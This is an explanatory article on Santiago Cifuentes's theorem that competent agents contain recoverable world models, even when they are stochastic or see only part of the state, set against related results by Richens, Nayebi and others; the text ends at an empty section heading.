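# Santiago Cifuentes's agent-foundations work: which agents contain world models

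## Cifuentes, Dovetail Research and the theorem the work starts from

Santiago Cifuentes works in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and what properties a capable agent must have. Cifuentes's only known work in the field so far is a short paper on whether an agent that acts well in many situations must contain a model of its surroundings, a question older than the field.

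Some builders of AI agents train a predictor of the environment, called a world model, and let the agent plan with it. Others train the agent only to act ("model-free" training), partly because accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a similar approach in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good enough at enough goals must contain a world model, however it was trained. They showed that an outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) from the agent's choices alone. In this line of work, "world model" means an approximation of those probabilities that an outsider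 can recover in this way.

The DeepMind proof assumed an agent that never randomizes and sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) dropped both assumptions and also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

### The public record

In an introductory comment on LessWrong, a forum where many agent-foundations researchers post, Cifuentes reported having been a fellow at Dovetail Research since November 2025 and a silent reader of the forum since 2023. Cifuentes aimed to extend existing results on which agents contain world models, such as the DeepMind paper, and to find a more general definition of a world model. Dovetail then announced a talk by Cifuentes for 31 January 2026, open to anyone, on extending the DeepMind theorem to non-deterministic agents and partially observable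 environments. The paper is dated 4 February, four days later, and acknowledges funding from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research.

The paper extends earlier results but keeps DeepMind's notion of a world model, so the more general definition is still to come. As of June 2026, Cifuentes's LessWrong profile held only that comment, and no later post is known. No statements by Cifuentes on AI risk or AI governance are known either. The nearest thing to a stated motive in the paper is the remark that knowing whether an agent has a model of its world is a step towards understanding its capabilities and limitations.

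The argument that this work matters for safety comes from Dovetail, a small research group that works on agent foundations. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* starts from the belief that powerful AI poses an urgent existential risk, but concedes that the arguments for this are so far conceptual, give little precise guidance, and leave many machine learning engineers unpersuaded. Dovetail hopes to turn parts of those arguments into theorems, which could guide developers and help rival parties coordinate. It also hopes to learn which kinds of AI system are safe by studying general properties, such as how strong an optimizer a system is or how close its architecture is to that of an ideal agent. The group expects mathematics to be more efficient for this than experiments on existing models, and it calls these expectations bets. A theorem that derives an internal world model from competence alone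 fits the programme well, since it would apply to systems nobody has built yet. It remains unsettled whether such theorems will ever give engineers practical guidance.

The fellowship is a ten-week post in graduate-level mathematics. Dovetail (2025) advertised it at £36,000 a year pro rata, with extensions to a year for some fellows and a write-up due at the end. One sample project in the advertisement was to find a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result as the DeepMind theorem. Cifuentes's work on smaller sets of goals goes some way towards that. Dovetail (2026) invited applications for another ten-week round, this time from UK residents only.

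A few other researchers have noticed Cifuentes's work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University takes a different approach to the same problem. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi thanks Cifuentes for feedback on a draft and cites the paper among earlier recovery results. Alfred Harwood, who leads Dovetail with a colleague, thanks Cifuentes for comments on a draft explainer about another agent-foundations paper. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of the Qwen language models, mentions the paper in one sentence of its survey of related work, as an extension of the DeepMind theorem. None of this is published scrutiny of the proofs.

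### States, actions and goals

Both papers describe the world as a controlled Markov decision process, or cMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a fixed probability P(s'|s, a) of moving to each state s' after taking action a in state s. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, a cMDP has no reward, because the agent receives goals instead. The theorems require the cMDP to be finite and "communicating", which means that for any two states, some sequence of actions has a positive chance of leading from the first to the second.

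Cifuentes illustrates this with five states in a row, s₋₂, s₋₁, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, L and R. Action R moves the agent one place to the right with probability p_R and otherwise leaves it where it was. Action L does the same to the left with probability p_L. At the ends of the row, the outward action (R at s₂ or L at s₋₂) leads back to s₀. The paper doesn't give values for the two probabilities. If, for example, p_R = 0.8 and p_L = 0.6, then taking R four times moves the agent from s₋₂ to s₂ with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

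A policy is a rule that takes the history of all past states and actions and returns either the next action or a probability for each possible action. It is deterministic if, for every history, it gives one action probability 1. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so an experimenter can give the same agent different goals and see how its behaviour changes. In these theorems, the agent is defined only as a goal-conditioned policy, without reference to its weights or training.

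The goals are written in a fragment of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The fragment uses three operators. "Now" constrains the present state and action, "next" constrains the state and action one step later, and "eventually" requires the agent to reach some set of states and actions sooner or later. A goal is either a sequence of such requirements or a list of sequences, at least one of which the agent must satisfy. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence, and its width is the number of alternative sequences.

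One example is the goal "eventually be at one end of the row, and on the next step be at s₀", which has depth 2 and width 1. An agent that starts at s₀ and always moves left eventually reaches s₋₂, since it can repeat a failed step, and from there L returns it to s₀ with probability 0.6. An agent that always moves right succeeds with probability 0.8. Only the first arrival at an end counts, so if the agent reaches s₂ and the action R then fails, the goal has failed too. Richens and colleagues built this into their definition on purpose. If later arrivals also counted, the agent could repeat the attempt until it worked. Its chance of success would then be 1 whatever the value of p_R, and the goal would carry no information about the environment.

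An agent is δ-optimal for a set of goals if it achieves each of them with at least (1−δ) times the highest probability any policy could reach. In the example, the highest probability from s₀ is 0.8. Always moving left gives 0.6, three quarters of that, so it meets the standard from s₀ if δ is 0.25 or more. The example in Cifuentes's paper is slightly loose, because the definition requires this from every starting state, and an agent that starts at s₂ and moves left goes to s₁ and fails immediately. This doesn't affect the theorems. Because δ measures a relative shortfall, if the best policy achieves a goal 1% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 need only achieve it 0.75% of the time.

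### The theorem

Take an environment of this kind which the agent observes fully, and a deterministic agent that is δ-optimal for all goals of depth up to 2n+1. Write p for P(s'|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to s'. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate p̂ of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1−p) / (n(1−δ)) ),

and can do so for every choice of s, a and s'.

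The papers give this bound in terms of the goals' depth N, as √(2p(1−p)/((N−1)(1−δ))), rather than in terms of n, the number of visits to the pair (s, a) that a goal specifies. Such a goal has one step for the opening action and two for each visit, so N = 2n+1 and 2/(N−1) = 1/n.

For p = 0.8 and an optimal agent, the bound is about 0.13 with ten visits and 0.013 with a thousand. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fall 90% short of the best achievable probability on every goal, the same bounds require ten times as many visits. An agent therefore cannot be even weakly competent at every very long goal unless its policy encodes the environment in fine detail.

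### The proof as a choice between two bets

To estimate p, the experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. For the low bet, the agent must first take action L, then visit the pair (s, a) n times and land in s' on at most k of those visits. For the high bet, it must first take action R, then visit (s, a) n times and land in s' on more than k of those visits. The agent's first action therefore shows which bet it has chosen.

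The low bet has to list every pattern of hits and misses with k hits or fewer, because "at most k of n" is not a sequence of steps. The high bet lists all the other patterns. Together they make a goal of width 2ⁿ, which is already 1,024 sequences for ten visits.

In a finite communicating environment, the agent can reach s with probability 1 by following a deterministic rule. At each state it takes the action most likely to lead one step further along a path towards s, and after a failure it continues from wherever it is. The goals set no deadline, so delay does not lower its chance of success. Once the agent is at s and takes action a, the next state is s' with probability p, and the agent cannot change that probability. The number of hits X in n visits therefore follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p. The best achievable probability is P(X ≤ k) for the low bet and P(X >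 k) for the high bet.

The experimenter repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The high bet is nearly safe when k is small, and the low bet is nearly safe when k is close to n, so the agent has to switch from high to low somewhere in between. In the five-state example, let the unknown be the chance that R takes the agent from s₀ to s₁, which is 0.8, and let n = 10.

| k | Low bet wins (at most k hits) | High bet wins (more than k hits) | Optimal agent takes | Agent with δ = 0.5 may take |
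|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | high | high |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | high | high |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | low | either |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | low | low |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | low | low |

The optimal agent first takes the low bet at k = 8, so the estimate is 8/10. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median of X. The median of a binomial distribution lies within one of its mean np, so the estimate is off by less than 1/n. For large n, this is far smaller than the bound from the square-root formula. Richens and colleagues also note this, giving the error for small δ as a term of order δ/√n plus one of order 1/n.

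An agent with a positive δ may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least (1−δ) times the better bet's chance. The two chances add up to one, so whichever bet the agent takes must win with probability at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). For δ = 0.5 that minimum is one third, and k = 8 is the only value in the table at which the agent may take either bet. It therefore switches at 8 or 9, and the experimenter's estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

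The last step of the proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much probability can sit beyond a given distance on one side of the mean. Let k* be the smallest k at which the agent takes the low bet. Its choice there shows that P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), and its choice of the high bet one step earlier shows that P(X ≥ k*) has the same lower bound. So k* cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution, and Cantelli's inequality puts it within √(np(1−p)/(1−δ)) of np. Dividing by n gives the theorem's bound.

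The experimenter needs about n questions for each transition and looks only at the first action of each answer. The experimenter never observes the environment make a transition, so the estimate comes entirely from the policy. In this sense, the agent "contains" the model.

### What the theorem does not force an agent to know

The method can miss rare transitions. Suppose that p = 0.001 and n = 500. The chance of no hits in 500 visits is about 0.61, so even an optimal agent takes the low bet at k = 0, and the estimate is zero. On these questions the agent behaves as it would if the transition were impossible. In Richens and colleagues' formula, the error can be large relative to p when p is small. From this they conclude that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

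Agents that care only about the next step need no world model. From s₀, for example, R is the best action for the goal "be at s₁ on the next step" whether p_R is 0.99 or 0.01. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy places no useful limit on any transition probability. The need to encode the environment comes from comparing one long course of action with another.

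The theorem also requires the agent to be δ-optimal, which is a demanding condition because it rules out failing badly at any goal in the set, and real agents do fail badly at some. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving some of them more experience than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the recovery procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth that an agent could handle with an average shortfall of 4% or less. One small synthetic environment is limited evidence, but the result suggests that the worst-case condition is stronger than recovery requires. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem for average performance.

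Richens and colleagues see a use for the theorem in AI safety. Several proposals for checking an AI system's plans before it acts require an accurate model of the environment, but model-free agents may come to operate in environments that nobody has managed to model. The theorem guarantees that a model can be extracted from such an agent if it is capable enough, and that the model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-horizon goals, where the danger is greatest. So far this is a guarantee in principle, and they leave scalable extraction methods to future work.

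Their proof uses each of its two simplifying assumptions, determinism and full observation, in one place. Because the agent is deterministic, its first action shows which bet it has taken. If it chose between L and R at random, a single action would reveal much less. Full observation lets the agent return to s between visits, since the rule for getting there depends on knowing the current state. Richens and colleagues named full observation as a limitation of their result, because they could not tell what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about the hidden part of its environment.

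## Agents that randomize

An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the low bet and the high bet wins half the time, whatever the value of p. A deterministic agent that knows nothing about p cannot match this, because it has to settle on one bet for each k, and for some values of p that bet almost always loses. With p = 0.8 and ten visits, for example, the bet on at most three hits wins less than once in a thousand attempts. δ-optimality is a condition on every goal, including the one the agent does worst at, so randomizing helps, and it might let an agent do tolerably well at everything without knowing its world. This matters in practice because common training methods such as PPO and the Dreamer family produce stochastic policies, as Nayebi points out.

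Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic agent "for simplicity", but their proof depends on that assumption because it uses a single action to assess each bet. A stochastic agent with δ = 0.2 may take a hopeless bet in up to a fifth of its attempts, and an observer who sees one action can't tell whether it came from one of those attempts. Cifuentes's first extension of the theorem instead uses the probabilities of the two actions, and shows that p can still be inferred from them as long as δ is below 1/2.

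### The theorem for stochastic agents

The environment and the goals are the same as before, and the agent's chance of success now averages over its own randomness as well as the environment's. Let C = log(2(1−δ)/(1−2δ)), with the natural logarithm. If a goal-conditioned policy, stochastic or not, is δ-optimal for all goals of depth up to 2n+1, and δ < 1/2, then its action probabilities determine an estimate p̂ with

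|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p)C / n ) + 2C/(3n) + 1/n.

For large n the first term dominates, so the error falls as 1/√n, the same rate as in the original bound.

The proof starts by limiting how often a δ-optimal agent can choose the worse of two bets. Suppose the better bet wins with probability 1/2 + ε and the worse one with probability 1/2 − ε. Choosing the worse bet with probability w lowers the agent's chance of success by 2εw, and δ-optimality allows a loss of at most δ(1/2 + ε). So w can be at most δ(1+2ε)/(4ε). When ε exceeds δ/(2(1−δ)), this limit is below one half, so the agent must favour the better bet, although it may still take the other one sometimes.

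The estimate is x/n, where x is the last k at which the agent does not favour "at most k hits". Cifuentes illustrates this with p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2. The margin is then 0.125, so the agent must favour any bet that wins with probability above 0.625.

| k | Low bet wins | High bet wins | Most weight the worse bet can get | Agent favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.882 | 0.23 | high |
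| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.30 | high |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.70 | either |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | 0.59 | either |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | 0.29 | low |
| 9 | 0.878 | 0.122 | 0.23 | low |

So x is 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. A deterministic agent with the same δ could only take bets that win with probability at least 0.444, so it would have to take the high bet at k = 6 and the low bet at k = 7.

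For a general bound, let α = 1/2 − δ/(2(1−δ)), which is 0.375 in the example. At k = x the agent does not favour the low bet, so the high bet's chance P(X > x) must be at least α. At k = x+1 it does favour the low bet, so P(X ≤ x+1) must also be at least α. Therefore x cannot be far above the mean number of hits, np, and x+1 cannot be far below it. By Bernstein's inequality, the probability that X exceeds np by t or more is at most exp(−t²/(2np(1−p) + 2t/3)), and the same limit holds for falling t or more below np. If t = √(2np(1−p)C) + 2C/3, where C = log(1/α), that probability is smaller than α. So x lies within t + 1 of np, and dividing by n gives the theorem. In the example, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.23, while the worst error the agent can actually cause is 0.10.

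### How much an agent can hide by randomizing

The table below compares the bounds for p = 0.35 and n = 100. The last column uses the deterministic formula with 2δ in place of δ.

| δ | Deterministic agent | Stochastic agent (Cifuentes) | Deterministic formula at 2δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.062 |
| 0.45 | 0.064 | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| 0.499 | 0.067 | 0.220 | above 1 |

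The last column follows from the fact that an agent that puts half its weight on the worse bet loses half as much as one that takes that bet outright. A stochastic agent can therefore favour the wrong bet exactly when a deterministic agent with twice the shortfall could take it. If the observer uses x+1 instead of x, and Cantelli's inequality replaces Bernstein's, the original proof gives the original bound with δ doubled.

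Cifuentes remarks that the stochastic bound has larger constants and a worse dependence on δ, and finds this reasonable because a stochastic agent can mix strategies instead of learning which is best. That explains the worse dependence on δ, but the larger constants come from the proof. At δ = 0, an optimal agent has to put all its weight on the better bet (unless the two are equal), so its choice reveals which bet is better, yet the bound is still 1.5 times the deterministic one. Bernstein's inequality helps when δ is close to 1/2. There C grows only logarithmically, and the theorem still gives a useful bound at δ = 0.499.

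At δ = 1/2 the method fails completely. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its bet, then plays that bet as well as possible, achieves each of these goals with probability exactly 1/2. No probability exceeds 1, so this agent always has at least half the best achievable probability. It behaves identically whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so its choices carry no information about p.

Cifuentes attributes this limit to the use of goals with two options, and a goal with three options supports this explanation. Suppose the agent must bet on whether the number of hits will be low, middling or high, and announces its choice by its opening actions. If n is large and p lies well inside one of the three ranges, the bet on that range is almost certain to win, so an agent with δ = 1/2 must choose it with probability at least about 1/2. No fixed set of probabilities can give that much to each of three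 bets, so the agent's behaviour must depend on p. A theorem for larger δ may well be possible, but the observer would at first learn only that p lies in one of a few ranges.

### Seeing only the actions

The estimator compares the probabilities of the agent's actions, which an observer can't always see. If the agent is a neural network, an observer who can inspect its output may be able to read the probabilities directly. Otherwise, the observer has to estimate them by asking the agent the same question many times, resetting it each time, and counting how often it takes each action.

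The number of repeats needed depends heavily on δ. When one bet is certain to win, an agent with δ = 0.2 takes it at least 80% of the time, and by Hoeffding's inequality 22 repeats are enough for the majority to be right with 98% probability. An agent with δ = 0.45 may take the same bet only 55% of the time, and the same guarantee requires nearly 800 repeats. The observer also needs the majority to be right at almost every k, because x is the last value at which the agent takes the high bet at least half the time. A single misleading count at k = 90 would give an estimate of 0.9. Cifuentes's theorem is about what the policy determines, so its truth doesn't depend on the number of repeats.

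### The analogy with primality testing

Cifuentes compares stochastic agents with randomized algorithms, which often require less insight into a problem than deterministic ones. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen bases. At least three quarters of the possible bases show that a composite number is composite, so a few dozen trials make an error extremely unlikely. The deterministic AKS test is always correct, but it relies on deeper facts about primes. Cifuentes also gives the example of deciding whether a polynomial in many variables is identically zero. This is easy to do by evaluating the polynomial at random points, while the best deterministic methods use more of the structure of polynomials and run more slowly.

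The analogy fits the theorem poorly, though it explains why one might expect randomness to substitute for knowledge. Miller–Rabin uses randomness to gather evidence and then gives an answer that is almost always correct, whereas the hedging agent uses it to choose between answers. The agent can't improve its odds by repeating the choice, because its first action commits it to one bet. An agent that used random computation to find the better bet, and then took that bet 99% of the time, would reveal p about as clearly as a deterministic agent.

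The theorem also doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its choices. It shows that a competent agent's policy contains information about its environment, but not that the agent has what Cifuentes calls a deeper understanding of the task. Similarly, anyone who can query a Miller–Rabin or AKS program can use its answers to sort primes from composites, even though the two programs rest on different amounts of number theory. The looser bound for stochastic agents is not evidence that they understand less.

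### Good on average instead of good at every goal

Cifuentes no longer assumes that the agent is deterministic, but still requires it to be δ-optimal for every goal in the set. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet this requirement for any useful δ. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the requirement is unrealistic in general. They proved that if a deterministic agent chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, for which it is not δ-optimal.

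That result covers only deterministic agents without memory and does not extend to stochastic agents that can use their history. For example, an agent that picks its first action at random 10% of the time and otherwise acts optimally is not optimal, but its δ is at most 0.1 for goals of any depth. Few real agents err so evenly across goals. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) argues for a theory that covers agents which act stochastically and do badly at some goals, so long as their average shortfall is small. Lu and colleagues name stochastic agents as the next step for their own work.

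Nayebi had proved such a theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The environment is again finite, communicating and fully observed, and actions must have some effect on what happens next. The goals are the same two-way bets. δ̄ is an upper limit on the agent's relative shortfall from the best achievable probability, averaged over all combinations of s, a, s' and k (from 0 to n), so the shortfall for any single combination can be large.

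Nayebi's estimator adds up probabilities where Cifuentes's compares them. If h(k) is the probability that the agent takes the high bet at k, the estimate is (h(0) + h(1) + … + h(n) − 1/2)/n, cut off at 0 and 1. For an optimal agent, the sum simply counts the values of k below the median number of hits. For any γ between 0 and 1/2, the average error over all transitions is then at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n, where t = √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1+2γ).

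A sharper version replaces 1/√n with twice the average of √(p(1−p)/n). When the better bet wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the agent's weight on the worse bet is at most its shortfall divided by c. The same inequality gives Cifuentes's margin. The agent may favor either option on closer bets, but each transition has only about 2t√(np(1−p)) of these. With δ̄ = 0.05, n = 100 and γ = 0.2, the first two terms come to 0.24. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.4, they come to 0.086.

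Cifuentes's bound shrinks to zero as n grows, but this one stays above δ̄. A better estimator could not remove the problem entirely, because an agent may be optimal for most transitions and always take the high bet for the rest, whatever their probabilities. Its average shortfall can be small, but its choices give no information about those other transitions. Nayebi's guarantee therefore covers only the average error, and the estimate for any particular transition may be badly wrong.

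The two estimators are also robust to different faults. If p = 0.35 and an agent always puts 80% of its weight on the better bet, the agent is δ-optimal for these goals with δ = 0.2. Cifuentes's estimator recovers 0.35 for large n, because the agent always favours the right bet. Nayebi's estimator gives 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41, and more visits don't reduce the error. If an agent is instead optimal for n = 100 except at k = 90, where it takes the high bet, that mistake moves Cifuentes's estimate to 0.90 and changes Nayebi's by only 0.01. Cifuentes's theorem excludes the second agent because that agent fails almost completely at one goal.

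Adding up also needs fewer samples when an observer sees only actions. Sampling one action for each k gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, and the standard error in the final figure is at most about 1/(2√n), or 0.05 for a hundred visits.

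## Agents that cannot see the full state

The theorems so far assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Cifuentes drops this assumption by adding a set of observations and an observation kernel Ω(o|s), the probability that the agent receives observation o when the true state is s. The policy now depends on the history of observations and actions instead of the history of states. The transition probabilities and goals stay the same, so the goals still refer to true states, whether or not the agent can see them.

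Cifuentes's first example adds an unreliable sensor to the five-state row. With probability p_F the agent observes FAIL, and otherwise it sees its state correctly. Let p_F = 0.1, with p_R = 0.8 and p_L = 0.6 as before, and let the goal be to reach either end and be at s₀ on the next step. Suppose an agent moves left when the sensor works and right when it fails. It gets back to s₀ with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from s₋₂ and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from s₂. Starting from s₀, it reaches s₋₂ first about 98% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.53. (The paper adds the two probabilities without weighting them, which would give 0.62, higher than the chance from either end. Nothing later depends on this.) At s₂ the agent succeeds only if the sensor fails, and if it fails again on the next step, the agent has achieved the goal without knowing it. An agent that ignores the sensor and always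 moves right succeeds with probability 0.8, the best any agent could do even with a perfect sensor.

Ignoring observations doesn't always work so well. In another of Cifuentes's examples, states s₁ and s₂ give the same observation, s₃ gives a different one, and transitions are deterministic. To get from s₁ to s₃, the agent must take one action in s₁ and the other in s₂. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current observation takes the same action in both states, so it never reaches s₃. An agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random reaches s₃ with probability 1. This is why Cifuentes extended the theorem to stochastic agents before turning to partial observability. A deterministic agent with memory could also reach s₃, by remembering its last action and taking the other one next.

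### Why the bound still holds

Cifuentes's Theorem 3 extends the bound for stochastic agents, unchanged and under the same conditions on the agent, to any partially observable environment whose underlying cMDP is finite and communicating. The observation kernel can be arbitrary and doesn't appear in the error bound.

The earlier proof needed full observation only to show that the best policy wins the low and high bets with their binomial probabilities. Hiding the state can't raise these probabilities, because an agent that sees everything can ignore what it sees. Cifuentes shows that hiding the state doesn't lower them either.

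Suppose the agent makes its bet with its first action and then chooses every later action uniformly at random. The agent ignores its observations, and for any sequence of states the probabilities of the possible observations add up to one, so they drop out of the calculation. The agent is then walking randomly through a finite communicating environment, so with probability 1 it takes action a in state s as many times as the goal requires. Each time, the next state is s' with probability p. By induction on the number of times, any particular sequence of n outcomes in which s' occurs r times has probability pʳ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and adding up these sequences gives the same binomial probabilities as before. The rest of the proof for stochastic agents then applies without change.

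The proof uses random actions, but a deterministic agent could do as well by repeating a fixed list of actions that has some chance of reaching (s, a) from every state. Such a list always exists in a communicating environment, because one can build it by handling the possible starting states one at a time. The original bound of Richens and colleagues therefore carries over for deterministic agents too.

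### What a blind agent has to know

The theorem applies even to an agent that receives the same observation in every state. This agent never finds out where it is or what its actions have done, yet an outsider can work out all the transition probabilities from its choices. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and offers three explanations.

An optimal agent needs knowledge only for its opening choice, when it judges whether "at most k hits" is more likely than "more than k hits". After that, it can move at random, without needing to navigate. But it has to make the opening choice correctly for every transition and nearly every k, so its answers together describe the whole environment.

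Cifuentes also points out that the goals refer to the hidden states. Whether the blind agent wins a bet depends on events it never observes, and it can choose the better bet only if its policy reflects the probabilities of those events.

The remaining explanation is that nothing penalizes delay. In the five-state row, an agent that sees its state can take R at s₀ about once every 2.3 steps, while a blind agent acting at random does so once every six steps. In an environment where the agent must make fifty correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start, random action takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps on average. The theorem still counts that agent as optimal. Cifuentes suggests that the result might become false if agents had to trade success against speed. This could happen in the five-state row, because each hit takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and returning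 takes time, so a penalty for delay would favour the low bet. The agent's first action would then depend on travel times as well as on p.

The assumption that the agent is competent at these goals already contains much of the conclusion. Suppose that p is either 0.3 or 0.7 and that all observations are identical, so a blind agent behaves the same way in both worlds. With 100 visits and k = 50, the low bet is almost certain to win in one world and the high bet in the other. However the agent divides its probability between the bets, it wins at most about half the time in one of the worlds. No blind agent can therefore be δ-optimal in both worlds with δ = 0.4. If it is competent in the actual world, its information about p must have come from outside its observations, for example from a designer who built it in or a training process that scored its attempts using the true states.

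An agent that sees everything also needs this information in advance, because it places its bet before it has watched any transitions. But it could have learned p by watching earlier, whereas a blind agent's competence at these goals amounts to little more than having the right probabilities. The theorem adds a measure of how accurate those probabilities must be and a method for extracting them. Richens and colleagues say that their own theorem does not support deeper claims about what an agent knows about its environment, a caution that matters even more here.

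### Goals about observations

To avoid the oddity, Cifuentes suggests stating the goals over observations instead of states, but then the theorem fails. If all states look alike, only the agent's actions determine whether it achieves such a goal. The same policy is then optimal for all transition probabilities, so an outsider can't infer them from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could still recover from an agent that is good at such goals.

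Whether goals over observations are enough to recover p_R depends on the observation kernel. In the row with the unreliable sensor, they are enough for an outsider who knows that the sensor never reports a wrong state, so that the agent is at s₀ whenever it sees s₀. The outsider can offer bets on how often the agent next sees s₁, out of n occasions when it sees s₀ and takes R. The probability of seeing s₁ next is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Similar bets on seeing FAIL next reveal p_F = 0.1, so the outsider can calculate p_R = 0.72/(1 − p_F) = 0.8.

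An outsider can learn less in the three-state example. If s₁ and s₂ swapped roles, including which of them the agent starts in, every sequence of actions would still produce the same observations. More generally, if two environments give the same probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions, each policy does equally well in both at every goal over observations. An outsider therefore can't tell from an agent's competence at such goals which of the two environments it is in.

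### Recovering predictions instead of hidden states

Two results from 2026 recover predictions of observations. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi uses predictive-state representations, which describe an agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations instead of hidden states. A "test" is a sequence of actions together with the observation sequences that count as success. In the sensor example, the test "take R twice and see s₂ at the end" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58, from s₀. The predictive state after a history is the list of these probabilities for a chosen set of tests.

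Nayebi's agent bets for or against the success of a test, and the environment then runs the actions the test prescribes. As in Nayebi's theorem for full observation, a small average shortfall limits how much weight the agent puts on the less likely outcome when the probability of success is far from 50%. Suppose half the tests have a probability of success of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and the average shortfall over all tests is 5%. On that half, the agent puts an average of at most 15% of its weight on the less likely outcome.

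These bets show which side is more likely, but they needn't reveal the probabilities themselves. Nayebi proves this with an environment of four hidden states. The agent starts in one of two states that look the same, with probability r of starting in the first. Whatever it does, it then sees 0 forever if it started in the first state and 1 forever if it started in the second. As long as r is above 1/2, it is best to bet on a test exactly when an unbroken run of zeros would count as success. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

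To recover the probability, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent prefers to bet on zeros six times if r = 0.6 and nine times if r = 0.9. The estimate is the agent's probability of choosing the test, averaged over the lotteries. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ̄, its mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.07 if δ̄ = 0.001 and 0.15 if δ̄ = 0.01. Suppose also that a finite set of tests determines all the others linearly, and that the observer can query the agent after enough different histories. If the average shortfall is small enough, the observer can then recover the rules for updating these predictions after each action and observation.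 The resulting model predicts what the agent will see without using hidden states.

An agent also needs memory to do well on these tests. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a test has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories falls short on this test by at least 44% on average. The blind agent in Cifuentes's proof needs no such memory, because it acts at random after placing its bet.

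Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment can restart, so that the same history can occur again. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) They prove that any agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a predictive model of the environment's observations. Nayebi's four-state environment shows why restarts help. Without them, the chance event that r describes happens only once. With ten episodes, the agent can bet on seeing zeros in at most seven of them. The better choice now depends on r, because this bet wins with probability 0.83 if r = 0.6 but 0.07 if r = 0.9.

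A long history can take a very long time to recur exactly. A particular sequence of twenty coin tosses comes up about once in a million episodes. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to nearly the same belief about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Their result requires an optimal agent, while Nayebi's allows one that falls short of optimal on average.

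### Do Cifuentes and Nayebi disagree?

Nayebi writes that under partial observability, low regret does not in general reveal the transition probabilities between hidden states. In a November 2026 blog post, Nayebi explains that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so even a competent agent may be unable to identify the true dynamics. This claim seems to contradict Theorem 3.

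The difference arises because Nayebi's tests are about observations, while Cifuentes's goals are about states. If all states look alike, an agent can score perfectly on Nayebi's tests and still have to guess at random on each of Cifuentes's bets. Nayebi's paper describes Cifuentes's result as one for "fully observed goals".

Nayebi argues that the chances of winning the two bets become mixtures over the hidden states that fit the current observation. This is true if the goal counts visits by what the agent sees, but if it counts visits to the true state s, the chances are exactly binomial, as Cifuentes proved. The four-state example doesn't contradict Theorem 3, and its goals are only one reason. Its environment also isn't communicating, since the agent can never return to the states it started from, and r is the probability of a starting state, not of a transition.

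Goals over hidden states are natural because people usually want an agent to bring about a real result. A doctor, for example, tries to cure an infection, not just to get a normal temperature reading. But confirming that an agent is good at such goals requires access to the hidden states, while Nayebi's tests require only a record of actions and observations.

### What a more general definition would have to settle

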